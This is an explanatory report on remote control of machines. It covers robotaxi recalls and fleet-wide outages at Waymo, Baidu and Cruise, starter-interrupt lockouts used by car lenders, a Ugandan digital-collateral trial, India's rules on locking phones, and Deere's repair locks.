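American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for these buses but drove on too early. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator. The software had long included a feature that kept the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car to clear the way.

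| Date | Days since first known incident | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | 0 | A Waymo slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it |
| 17 October | 25 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | 38 | Waymo decides to release a correction outside its normal schedule |
| 5 November | 44 | The first cars receive the update |
| 17 November | 56 | The last of the 3,067 affected cars receives it |
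| 2 December | 71 | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | 79 | Waymo files the recall with NHTSA |

The recall was a formality, since every car already had the new software three weeks before Waymo filed the form. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Remote control shortens only the installation of a fix, which in this case took less than two weeks, after more than five weeks spent finding the fault and deciding what to do about it.

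The update channel had also spread the fault. The August release went out to most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo said 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. A mechanical defect often affects only some of the cars in a recall, but a bad software release gives every car the same fault within weeks.

Waymo found the first incident through its own monitoring, but outsiders supplied much of the later evidence. NHTSA began its investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. In its opening notice, NHTSA (2025) reasoned that earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that film passing cars, so the school district had evidence that did not depend on Waymo. A customer who rents a warehouse robot may have no comparable evidence, because the maker often holds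 the most detailed logs.

### Did the update cure the fault?

Every car received the update, but some continued to pass school buses illegally. By late January 2026 the Austin district had counted 23 violations, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall. Austin and Atlanta schools both asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were arriving or leaving. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

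NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the update is weaker evidence against the update than it seems. Only eight weeks separate the first known incident from the end of the update, whereas NHTSA had almost a year afterward to collect more. Most incidents could therefore fall in the later period even if each car broke the rule less often than before. The total is not public, so outsiders cannot work out the rate. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). School Bus Fleet (2026) notes that Austin recorded thousands of violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers.

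At least one of the later incidents had a cause that this update could not have removed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes it. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and nobody was hurt.

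The car's first decision was right, and a person more than a thousand miles away reversed it. The NTSB has not yet determined why. The incident is a reason not to assume that a remote human always makes a robot safer, particularly when the human has only a few seconds and a camera feed to go on. A car that detects a stop arm could stay stopped until the arm goes back in, whatever the remote employee answers.

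### A restriction works faster than a repair

Waymo's next large recall shows how well central control can work. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted all 3,791 affected cars on the same day. It changed their maps and used weather controls to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. The recall covered software going back to March 2022, so the fleet may have had this weakness for four years before the incident exposed it.

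Waymo could act within a day by keeping its cars off roads where they might drive into water, without first repairing the software. New driving software needs testing because a hurried correction can introduce another fault, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May. A robot lessor could also restrict its robots before repairing them, for example by barring them from carrying heavy loads near people while engineers looked for a fault. The customer would lose only that function for a few weeks.

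Flooding still caused problems for Waymo after the restriction. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo reduced its fleet to prepare for a storm, but floods still disabled one car in San Francisco and another car blocked a flooded junction. Waymo paused the whole service at about 11 a.m.

### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had earlier shown that remote corrections can be fast but do little to help a company that regulators no longer trust. On 23 March 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco misjudged how an articulated bus would move and ran into the back of it. Cruise corrected the software in all 300 affected cars within two days.

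In the second, much more serious case, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian on 2 October 2023 and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her too. The car's software misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days later. On 7 November, 36 days after the crash, it recalled 950 cars for a software change that would keep a car still after a crash like this one.

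It is unknown whether the change would have worked on public roads without a driver, because Cruise never resumed driverless rides and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise had left the dragging out of early reports to regulators, and in 2024 it admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine. A company that controls its machines remotely usually also controls the recordings of what they did, and regulators depend on the company to provide those recordings.

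### How many vehicles get the repair

An ordinary recall depends on owners bringing their cars to a workshop after the manufacturer writes to them. In 2015 NHTSA estimated that about a quarter of recalled vehicles in the United States went unrepaired. At that rate, around 770 of Waymo's 3,067 cars would have kept the school bus fault. Waymo updated all of them without having to notify owners, because it owned every car.

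This comparison overstates what wireless updates achieve on their own. Waymo could also have repaired every car in a workshop, since the cars return to its depots anyway. That would have taken longer, but no car would have been missed because its owner had ignored a recall letter or sold the car. Private owners can put off a wireless update too, though installing one is much less trouble than a trip to the dealer. NHTSA's average does not separate wireless recalls from workshop recalls, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from wireless delivery rather than ownership.

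The maker of a rented robot often owns it, as Waymo owns its cars, but the customer may decide when to install the software, as Spot's customers normally do. A lease that let the maker install urgent safety updates after a short delay would bring the share of robots updated close to Waymo's level. However, the school bus recall shows that the danger can remain even after every machine has the new software.

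### San Francisco: too many questions at once

On the evening of 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, though, a car first sent a request for a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the street waiting for answers.

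Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars share ten remote assistants and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the assistants can give 1,200 answers an hour. On a normal day, each car sends a request every two hours, which makes 500 requests an hour, and hardly any car has to wait. In a power cut, each car sends a request after every 15 minutes of driving. If answers were instant, the cars would send nearly 4,000 requests an hour, more than three times what the assistants can handle. The queue therefore grows until each car gets an answer only every 50 minutes (1,000 cars ÷ 1,200 answers an hour). The car drives for 15 of those minutes and stands still for the other 35, so about 700 cars are standing in the street at any moment.

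Doubling the staff would cut the wait to ten minutes, but 400 cars would still be stopped. Avoiding the queue would take more than 30 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. The company saves money by sharing a small staff among many cars, which works only if the cars need help at different times.

Waymo suspended its rides at 5:55 p.m. and tried to park its cars or return them to its depots. The streets did not clear quickly, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. During the worst part of the outage, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, but staff had to retrieve the other cars in person. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Like remote assistance, the hotline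 was vulnerable to a surge in demand.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". That is mostly right, although the software's requests for confirmation overwhelmed the staff. In a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Staff who handle each car separately may therefore free one that is still blocked by another.

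In a wide outage, Waymo can now send one instruction to the whole fleet, so that cars at dark junctions don't have to ask for guidance, as its product manager Chinmay Jain explains in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This prevents a queue of requests. But a mistaken instruction would reach every car at once, and the method works only for shortages that Waymo has foreseen. It also cannot help cars that have run out of charge. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that this happened to cars caught in San Francisco's holiday gridlock on 4 July 2026, and that they blocked traffic.

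### Wuhan: stopping where they stood

The Chinese company Baidu had a more dangerous stoppage in Wuhan, where its Apollo Go service runs one of its largest fleets. Police began receiving reports of stationary cars at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who said 100 or more cars had stopped. Some stopped in the lanes of fast ring roads, where other drivers hit them from behind, though police reported no injuries.

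*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from Lu Guanggu, a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app showed the trip as still in progress, and customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, a recorded message gave a "network issue" as the cause. The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. The trip should have taken 20 minutes but took nearly two hours.

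Baidu had still not published the cause by September. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken connection between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software, since so many cars stopped together. A commentary published by iFeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the connection broke and adds that this made the cars stop where they were. If so, the cars did what their designers intended. Stopping in place is sensible for one faulty car on a quiet street, but it put passengers in danger when about a hundred cars did it on busy roads.

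In San Francisco, the cars could reach Waymo but its staff couldn't answer fast enough, while in Wuhan the cars probably couldn't reach Baidu at all. In both cities, many cars needed the same service at the same moment and had no good way to manage without it. Engineers had warning of this problem, because in June 2022 nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco after losing contact with the company's servers.

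The car needs to judge its surroundings with its own sensors and choose the least dangerous option, even when it is offline. Pulling over isn't always that option, as the Cruise car showed when it pulled over with a woman underneath it. China has moved towards requiring cars to make this judgement. Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) announces a mandatory national standard, in force from July 2027, with rules on when and how a self-driving car must bring itself to a safe stop. According to iFeng, the draft sent for approval in June required the car to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance by itself.

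The consequences for Baidu lasted much longer than the outage. Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a partial return in August, limited to outlying districts. In one of them, users waited a long time without finding a car. The outage also affected other companies, because China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, as The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports. Some cities had resumed issuing them by July.

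### Recalls and fleet-wide stops of other robots

There appears to be no public record of a safety recall or a fleet-wide stop ordered by the maker for rented warehouse robots or humanoids, but they may still have had dangerous faults. Carmakers must report safety defects to NHTSA, which publishes the reports. The American workplace safety agency inspects employers but does not run recalls, so the maker of a warehouse robot could fix a serious fault with an update and few people outside the company would hear of it.

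The nearest examples come from Starship Technologies, whose small six-wheeled robots deliver food on university campuses. Starship runs the robots itself, as Waymo does its cars. In October 2023 someone claimed there were bombs in the robots at Oregon State University. The university told people to keep away, Starship suspended the service, and operators moved robots to safe places by remote control. The threat was a hoax, but if it had been real, central control would have saved people from having to approach the robots.

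An incident at the University of Pittsburgh in 2019 shows the opposite risk, that a robot can endanger someone by stopping. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when a Starship robot stopped on the ramp she needed to reach the pavement. The lights changed while she was still in the street. The robot was small and slow, and it put her in danger only because of where it had stopped. The university paused the robots' trial.

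## Cars and solar panels that lenders can switch off

Lenders stop cars remotely to make borrowers pay, whereas robotaxi companies do it to prevent accidents. Most of the evidence on what happens when a company locks a machine over money comes from these lenders. Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2021) report in *Digital Collateral* that more than two million American vehicles have had such locks. The borrower normally owns the car and the lender has a claim on it as security, while a robot's maker often owns the robot outright, but the lock has much the same effect on the person who needs the machine.

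### How a starter-interrupt device works

A starter-interrupt device is a switch in the circuit that powers a car's starter motor. Dealers who lend to people with poor credit have it installed behind the dashboard, often with a satellite tracker. Opening the switch prevents a parked car from starting but doesn't stop a car already on the road, because an engine needs the starter motor only to start.

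*Preventing a Boom from Turning Bust* (Atta-Krah, 2016) describes some devices that work by code. After each payment, the lender gives the borrower a code to type into a small remote control, and the car starts normally until the next payment is due. The device flashes and beeps as that date approaches, and if the borrower has no new code by then, the car won't start. The code is an expiring permission, like Spot's licence, except that the borrower enters it by hand. Newer devices receive commands over a network, so the lender can lock or unlock the car at any time. Borrowers should get an emergency code that lets the car start for 24 hours, but some have complained that the codes don't work or that they get only one a month.

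Lenders and drivers disagree about whether these devices have ever stopped a moving car. T. Candice Smith told the Nevada legislature in 2013 that she was driving on Interstate 15 when her steering wheel locked and the car shut off, and she barely reached the shoulder. Thomas Hudson, a lawyer whose firm advises makers of the devices, replied in Auto Dealer Today's *Better Than Repossession* (2015) that nobody had verified a single case of a creditor stopping a moving vehicle. Hudson's point is fair, because a correctly wired starter switch cannot do what Smith described. A badly wired one might, and so might other equipment, such as the fuel cut-off valves and battery disconnect switches that *The Vehicle Monitoring and Collection Technology Era* (Elvy, 2024) mentions.

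The starter circuit is a useful safeguard because it doesn't depend on the lender's judgement. A lender who sends the command while the car is in traffic still cannot stop it. A software lock on a robot has no such limit unless the maker builds one.

### USASF's wrongful lockouts

The best-documented case of lockouts going wrong involves USASF Servicing, a Georgia company that collected car loans for an affiliated chain of used-car dealers, U.S. Auto Sales. The chain had 31 dealerships in the south-eastern United States and lent to its own customers. Nearly every car whose loan USASF handled had a starter-interrupt device. In August 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, sued USASF for unfair practices.

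CFPB's *Complaint* (2023) describes USASF's procedure. A borrower who missed one payment was in default. For the first four days, the car beeped for ten seconds whenever the driver turned it on or off. On the fifth day, USASF disabled the car. USASF's own policy was not to use the beeps or disable the car if the borrower had promised to pay.

USASF admitted that it had broken this policy tens of thousands of times since 2016. It wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times. In at least 5,200 of these cases the borrower was not in default or had promised to pay, and in another 1,500 USASF had explicitly promised not to disable the car. It also sent more than 71,000 wrongful warnings to people who had paid or were not in default, many of whom heard the beeps for four days.

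The company blamed programming errors, poor communication between systems, and human error. The procedure was vulnerable to all three. When a borrower phoned to promise a payment, somebody had to record the promise, and the record then had to reach the system that controlled the device before the fifth day. USASF also double-charged borrowers for insurance about 34,000 times, and after it changed software in 2019, it took more than 120 days on average to correct the mistake. Some borrowers fell behind on their loans because of the double charge. If a customer's account is wrong, an automatic lock can shut off the machine by mistake, and the customer may not find out about the error until the machine stops.

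The share of cars that USASF wrongly disabled can't be calculated from the published records, because they don't give the size of the fleet. The only clue is that about 64,000 customers bought one kind of loan insurance from the dealers between February 2017 and August 2021. If those customers' cars had made up the whole fleet, 7,500 wrongful lockouts would be one for every eight or nine cars. The real ratio is probably lower, because other customers didn't buy the insurance and the lockouts cover a longer period. The share of borrowers affected would be lower still if USASF disabled some cars more than once.

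The device's error rate depends on how many times USASF disabled cars in total, so knowing the size of the fleet would not be enough to calculate it. One lockout in ten was wrong if the total was 75,000, but only one in a hundred if it was 750,000. A robot maker that wanted to show that its lockouts were reliable would have to publish both the number of wrongful lockouts and the total number of lockouts.

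USASF wrongly repossessed at least 82 cars, about one for every 90 wrongful lockouts. A repossession required an agent with a truck, and USASF ordered one only when a borrower was 60 days late or had missed part of the down payment. It could lock a car sooner and without sending a truck. The court later accepted estimates that a typical wrongful lockout did $500 of harm and a typical wrongful repossession $5,000. Because there were so many more wrongful lockouts, they cost borrowers about $3.8 million in total, compared with $0.5 million for the wrongful repossessions.

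USASF filed for bankruptcy 23 days after the CFPB sued and never defended itself, so the case ended in a default judgment, in which a court treats the facts in the complaint as admitted. The US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Opinion and Order* (2024) found the company liable but refused at first to award damages, because the CFPB's lawyers had supplied the sums for each kind of harm. The CFPB returned with an expert who called the same sums conservative, and the judge accepted them. The court's *Order* (2024) awarded $32.6 million for consumers and a $10 million penalty. Almost two-thirds of the consumers' money was for false beeps, at $100 a day, a figure that might have been lower if anyone had challenged it.

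A judgment against a bankrupt company may be worth much less than its face value. What was left of USASF had to be split between the CFPB's claim for consumers and the claims of other unsecured creditors, and the penalty ranked behind them all. A customer who relies on suing after a wrongful lockout therefore also needs the company to stay solvent long enough to pay.

### Stranded drivers and state rules

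Individual complaints show how little a driver can do once the car is locked. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that Erin Hayes forgot a payment in 2013 and found at work, 20 minutes from home, that her car beeped instead of starting. Her lender had installed the locking device without telling her. When she phoned, the lender unlocked the car for an hour and said it would lock it again if she hadn't paid by then. Elvy describes a man in Georgia whose car would not start one night in 2022, in a town he didn't know. He said he had paid off the loan two years earlier, but the device was still in the car and nobody had taken responsibility for removing it.

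The trackers sold with these devices have caused other harm. One lender used a tracker to find and repossess the car of a woman who had driven to a shelter to escape an abusive husband. The trip had allegedly taken her outside the four counties where her loan agreement allowed her to drive, and she feared that her husband could learn the shelter's address from the towing company.

According to Pew, about half a dozen states had laws on the devices by 2018, including California, Colorado, Connecticut, Nevada, New Jersey and New York. All of them required lenders to at least tell borrowers about the device, and New York required written notice by certified mail. Most also required 24 or 48 hours' notice before a lockout, and many included a grace period or an emergency override. Colorado prohibited lockouts that would endanger the people in the car, such as one while it was moving.

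These rules address different failures. Disclosure would have helped Hayes before she signed, and a day's notice would have reminded her to pay before she left for work. Notice would also have let USASF's customers point out a mistake, but that would have helped only if the company corrected the record in time. None of this helps a borrower who knows about the deadline but has no money. Sophia Romero, a legal aid lawyer in Nevada, told Pew that many clients' loan payments fell due at the end of a pay period, when they had little money left. Their cars were off most of the time, so they couldn't get to work, which made the next payment even harder.

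Nevada went further than the others by treating a lockout as a repossession. Elvy recommends the same approach elsewhere, so that a lender who disables a car must avoid a breach of the peace, as a repossession agent must. That would settle for consumers whether a lockout counts as a repossession, a question that remains open for businesses that rent robots. North Carolina, where Hayes lives, had no law on the devices, and its justice department took the general law on repossession to permit them. In 2021, Illinois legislators proposed banning the use of the devices solely to secure payment.

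### The lenders' defence

Lenders argue that the alternative to a lockout is repossession. Hudson responds to the critics' usual example, a mother who finds at two in the morning that she can't drive her sick child to hospital. If the lender had repossessed the car, Hudson writes, it would be in a locked yard until the next day, and she would have to pay for towing and storage. With a lockout, she can phone and have a working car at once. Repossessions also sometimes become violent, which a remote lock avoids. Outside Nevada, a lockout doesn't appear on a borrower's credit record as a repossession.

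This is a good argument only when the lender would otherwise have repossessed the car, and often it would not have. USASF disabled cars on the fifth day of delinquency and generally repossessed them only after the sixtieth. A borrower who was three weeks late and then caught up would have kept driving throughout if repossession had been the lender's only option. Lenders can use a cheaper sanction earlier and more often, so remote disabling may replace some repossessions and still leave more people without a car.

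Hudson's mother also needs somebody to answer the phone at two in the morning, or an emergency code that works. Hudson adds that lenders usually time lockouts for the early hours, when the borrower is probably asleep. This makes the lock less likely to interrupt a journey, but a borrower may first learn of it during a night-time emergency.

Lenders also argue that locks widen access to credit. If a lock makes people more likely to repay, a lender can lend to people it would otherwise refuse, or offer them a better car. This could benefit many borrowers, since the vice-president of one device company has estimated that up to 70% of vehicles bought with loans to people with poor credit have tracking or lockout equipment. Atta-Krah objects that installing a lock doesn't show whether a borrower can afford the loan. A lender who relies on the lock instead of checking the borrower's income may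 lend to people who are bound to default, and may then sell the loans to investors. Atta-Krah shows that defaults on these loans were rising in 2014, but many other things could have caused the rise.

The two sides disagree about why people fail to pay. If most of them have the money but prefer to spend it on something else, locking the device gets them to pay, and the lender can offer more loans. But if most don't have the money, locking it punishes them without recovering anything.

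### The solar experiment in Uganda

Gertler and colleagues tested the credit argument with a randomised trial in Uganda in 2019. They worked with Fenix International, then the country's largest supplier of home solar systems. Its most popular model powered a few lamps and a radio and charged phones. Customers paid for it in small instalments by mobile phone, and if they missed one, the battery stopped supplying electricity until they paid again. Once a customer owned the system, Fenix could offer a cash loan and use the same lock as security, an arrangement the economists call "digital collateral".

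Ordinary collateral does two things. It gives the lender something to sell if the borrower defaults, and it gives the borrower something to lose. A lock does only the second. The economists' model shows when that is enough. A household that has the money pays if

λ × v ≥ p

where v is what the electricity is worth to the household, λ is the share of that value that the lock removes, and p is the payment. Suppose that the payment is 3,000 Ugandan shillings and the electricity is worth 4,000. If the lock removes all of it, the household loses 4,000 by not paying, so it pays. If the lock removes only half, the household loses 2,000 and keeps its 3,000. A stronger lock therefore produces more payments. But a household with no money cannot pay either way, and the stronger lock costs it 4,000 instead of 2,000, with no gain to the lender. The model therefore implies that the lock that is best for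 everyone together may be a weak or delayed one.

In the trial, the loans were for school fees. Fenix lent 300,000 shillings, about $81, after a deposit of 50,000, and the borrower repaid 3,000 a day for 100 days. The researchers sent text messages to 27,081 customers who had paid off their systems, and 3,300 replied that they were interested. The researchers divided these customers at random into four groups:

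| Group | What they heard when deciding | Lock for missed payments? | Share who took a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured | The solar system would be security | Yes | 44% |
| Surprise unsecured | The solar system would be security | No, as they learned after accepting | 46% |
| Unsecured | No security needed | No | 51% |
| Control | No offer | Not applicable | 9%, by applying themselves |

A lock may change how people behave after they borrow, and it may also deter people who expect to have trouble paying. Comparing the surprise group with the other two separates these effects. The secured and surprise groups accepted the same offer, so they should contain similar people, and any difference in repayment comes from the lock's effect on behaviour. Neither the surprise group nor the unsecured group had a lock, so any difference in repayment between them comes from who chose to borrow.

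After 150 days, the secured group had repaid 70% of what it borrowed and the unsecured group 57%. Of the 13-point difference, about 9 points came from better behaviour and about 4 from better selection. By day 200, 66% of the secured borrowers had paid off the whole loan, compared with 47% of the unsecured ones. The total effect is well established, but the selection effect was not statistically significant. Some members of the surprise group learned the good news before they paid their deposits, which could have affected who went ahead. When the researchers counted only households that had paid their deposits before hearing the news, behaviour still explained most of the effect.

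These results partly support the lenders. Many people who would not have repaid an unsecured loan evidently had the money, because they repaid when they would otherwise have lost their solar power. Among borrowers who had been slower to pay for their solar systems, nearly all the improvement in repayment came from changes in behaviour. But a third of the secured borrowers still hadn't finished paying after 200 days, and some of them probably didn't have the money.

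The lock reduced Fenix's losses but did not make the loans profitable. The monthly return was −6.9% on the unsecured loans and −3.7% on the secured ones. That is a gain of 38 percentage points a year in the 2023 revision of the working paper, and 49 in the version that Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2024) published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*. For the trial, Fenix lent larger sums than usual and accepted customers it would normally have rejected. Its earlier school loans, which combined the lock with stricter selection, had earned 5.1% a month. This partly supports Atta-Krah, because the lock worked best alongside checks on the borrower and was a poor substitute for them.

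In families with three school-age children, the offer of a loan raised the share of children enrolled from 88% to 91% and spending on school by about a quarter. It had no significant effect on what families owned or owed. The gains came from the loan, as the groups with and without the lock did not differ significantly. The lock contributed to them only if no company would lend without it, which is plausible given how much money the unsecured loans lost.

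The median secured household spent 50 of the first 200 days without electricity from its system. Families chose some of those days, since they could skip a payment when they didn't need the lights, and paying more slowly lowered the effective interest rate. Other customers found the lock humiliating. Sun-Connect's *Remote Lockouts* describes Harima, a Ugandan customer who had understood and accepted the terms when she bought her system. When her lights went off, all her neighbours could see she had no money.

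Even in a closely supervised trial, administrators started 169 of 1,031 loans on terms that didn't match the borrower's group, and the errors lasted 17 days on average. Some customers with unsecured loans later bought an upgrade that put them on a contract with a lock. The problem was much smaller than USASF's but had a similar cause, in that a change to one part of the account altered what the lock could do.

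### What the trial cannot show about rented robots

The trial is good evidence that a lock makes people pay, but much weaker evidence that robot makers need one. A lock was Fenix's only practical sanction. It physically repossessed fewer than 5% of the systems whose owners defaulted, because its customers lived in remote places and it had little use for old parts. A robot that costs $150,000 to build is worth collecting from a warehouse, and the maker can rent it to somebody else. The maker can also sue the customer, which has a business address and a bank account.

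The argument about access to credit is weaker for the same reason. A large manufacturer doesn't need a lockout clause to persuade a robot company to rent to it. A new business without a credit record might, and the clause could replace a large deposit. The robot company could make the clause optional and charge less to customers who accept it, which would also show how much the clause is worth to each side.

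Ugandan borrowers owed a fixed sum that they had already received in cash, so they had little to dispute. A business may withhold rent because the robots don't work as promised, and the trial cannot show how a lock would affect that kind of dispute. The model suggests that when v is far larger than p, the customer pays whether or not it owes the money. Revlon faced that pressure when Logisticon disabled its warehouse software. If customers pay for this reason, a higher repayment rate would partly reflect the supplier's power, and a lender's accounts would not separate payments made under pressure from the rest.

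Locking a solar battery is also physically harmless. The household loses its light, but nothing falls over, and a late payment restores the power under the same agreement. The trial therefore does not show when it is safe to lock a machine that moves.

### India's limits on locking phones

Lenders in India and Mexico use similar locks on phones bought with loans. The Reserve Bank of India's *Responsible Business Conduct* directions (2026) are some of the most detailed rules so far on the practice. The central bank issued them on 6 August 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover phones, tablets and laptops. A bank may lock a device only to recover the loan that paid for it, and only if the contract expressly allows this. Fenix's school loans would not meet the first condition, because each was a separate loan secured by a solar system that the customer already owned.

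The rules set a timetable and protect some functions throughout:

- **Before 30 days late:** the bank may send notices but may not restrict the device.
- **From 30 to 60 days:** it may restrict functions gradually, but not outgoing calls.
- **After 60 days:** it may apply all the restrictions in the contract.
- **At all times:** incoming calls, text messages and emergency calls must work, and the borrower must still be able to use the device for work.

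Under the final rules, USASF would have had to wait 25 days longer before doing more than sending a notice. These rules are still looser than an earlier draft. Infinity Compliance's *RBI tightens rules for banks for disabling/restricting mobile devices* describes a version that made banks wait 90 days and barred them from restricting internet access, among other functions. *RBI curbs coercive loan recovery practices* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the wider framework also applies to other regulated lenders.

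Several provisions deal with errors like USASF's. The borrower must be able to see which restrictions are in force. The bank must lift them within an hour of receiving the money, and must give up control of the device once the loan is repaid. That last rule would have spared the man in Georgia a night away from home. If a bank wrongly restricts a device or unlocks it late, it owes the borrower 250 rupees (roughly $3) for every hour. The borrower doesn't have to prove a loss, so the bank has a reason to fix mistakes quickly.

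The compensation is capped at the amount of the loan. On a phone loan of 15,000 rupees, a bank would reach that cap after 60 hours and would owe nothing more under this rule for a longer lockout. An hourly payment for robots would have to be far higher to match a warehouse's losses. The protection for work would be even harder to copy, because a rented warehouse robot is used only for work, and a rule that kept it available for work would prohibit locking it at all.

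## Deere tractors: repair locks, stolen machines and the 2026 settlement

For years Deere & Company, the American maker of John Deere tractors, gave only its dealers the software needed to complete many repairs. A farmer who owned a tractor outright and fitted the right spare part could still have to wait for a dealer to make it work. In July 2026 Deere agreed to give the same tools to farmers, including those who lease their machines. Because it covers leased machines, the agreement is one of the closest precedents for rented robots, although it deals with repair and leaves Deere free to disable a machine remotely.

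### How software came to decide whether a tractor runs

A modern tractor contains many small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), which run the engine, the transmission and other parts. When an ECU detects a fault, it records a code. Some codes only warn the driver, while others reduce the engine's power or stop the machine to prevent damage. A mechanic has to read the code, fix the fault and often clear the code before the tractor works normally again.

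Replacing an ECU also requires pairing, which means installing software that matches the new unit to the particular tractor. Until somebody does this, even a genuine, correctly fitted unit may be useless. Makers of surgical robots and trains have also used electronic locks that blocked rival repairers.

Deere's tool for this work was Service ADVISOR. Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere* summarises the government's account of its two versions. Dealers had the full version. Farmers and independent mechanics could get Customer Service ADVISOR, which could not reprogram ECUs, gave only partial diagnostics and had no access to Deere's database of known faults and solutions. The government called the jobs that needed the full version "restricted repairs".

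Suppose an ECU fails on a combine harvester during the harvest. The farmer buys a replacement and fits it in an hour, but must wait three days for the dealer's technician to load the software, which takes only a few minutes. The farmer pays for the visit and loses three days of harvesting, which may cost far more than the part.

According to the government's complaint, internal documents show that Deere saw the restrictions as a way to sell more parts, which brought in a large share of its operating profit. Deere has neither admitted nor denied the allegations. In a statement quoted in Farm Policy News' *FTC Settlement Secures Right to Repair for Farmers*, the company says it wants to preserve equipment safety, among other things. Safety is a reasonable concern, since bad software in a large machine could hurt someone, but it does not explain why an independent mechanic couldn't install Deere's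 own unmodified software.

### Power cuts that came from emissions rules

Some of these power cuts exist because manufacturers had to comply with federal emissions rules. Many diesel tractors use selective catalytic reduction (SCR), in which a urea solution turns harmful nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. If the urea runs out or the system breaks, the engine still runs but pollutes much more. Manufacturers therefore programmed engines to lose power in stages, so that farmers could not ignore the fault. Engineers call this an "inducement", and farmers call the last stage "limp mode".

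The emissions rules required the engine to lose power, but they did not require that only a dealer be able to restore it. Even after a farmer had repaired the exhaust system and the tractor was no longer polluting, it could be stuck in limp mode until a dealer reset it. Deere was responsible for the delay between the repair and the reset. Leased robots may have the same problem, because a safety rule can require a robot to stop after a fault without requiring that only its maker be able to restart it.

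### The looted machines of Melitopol

Remote locking of Deere machines drew worldwide attention in 2022. After Russian forces occupied the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in early March, troops looted Agrotek, a local Deere dealership. Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* reports that they first took two combines, worth about £240,000 each, a tractor and a seed drill. In all, they took 27 machines worth about £4 million (almost $5 million), moving some more than 700 miles to Chechnya. Satellite trackers showed where the machines had gone. When the looters tried to start the combines, they found them remotely locked.

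Nearly all of this account comes from one unnamed Ukrainian businessman, whom CNN quoted on 1 May 2022. In the quotes about the lock, he mentions only harvesters. Later articles said the lock affected all 27 machines, so it is uncertain how many failed to start.

It is also unclear who sent the command. The trade magazine Farm Equipment and The Washington Times (2022) name the dealership, while Entrepreneur names Deere. *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022) attributes the lock to "unidentified Ukrainians". The dealership would have been a local business protecting its own stock, but if Deere sent the command, a company in Illinois could stop machines in a war zone on another continent.

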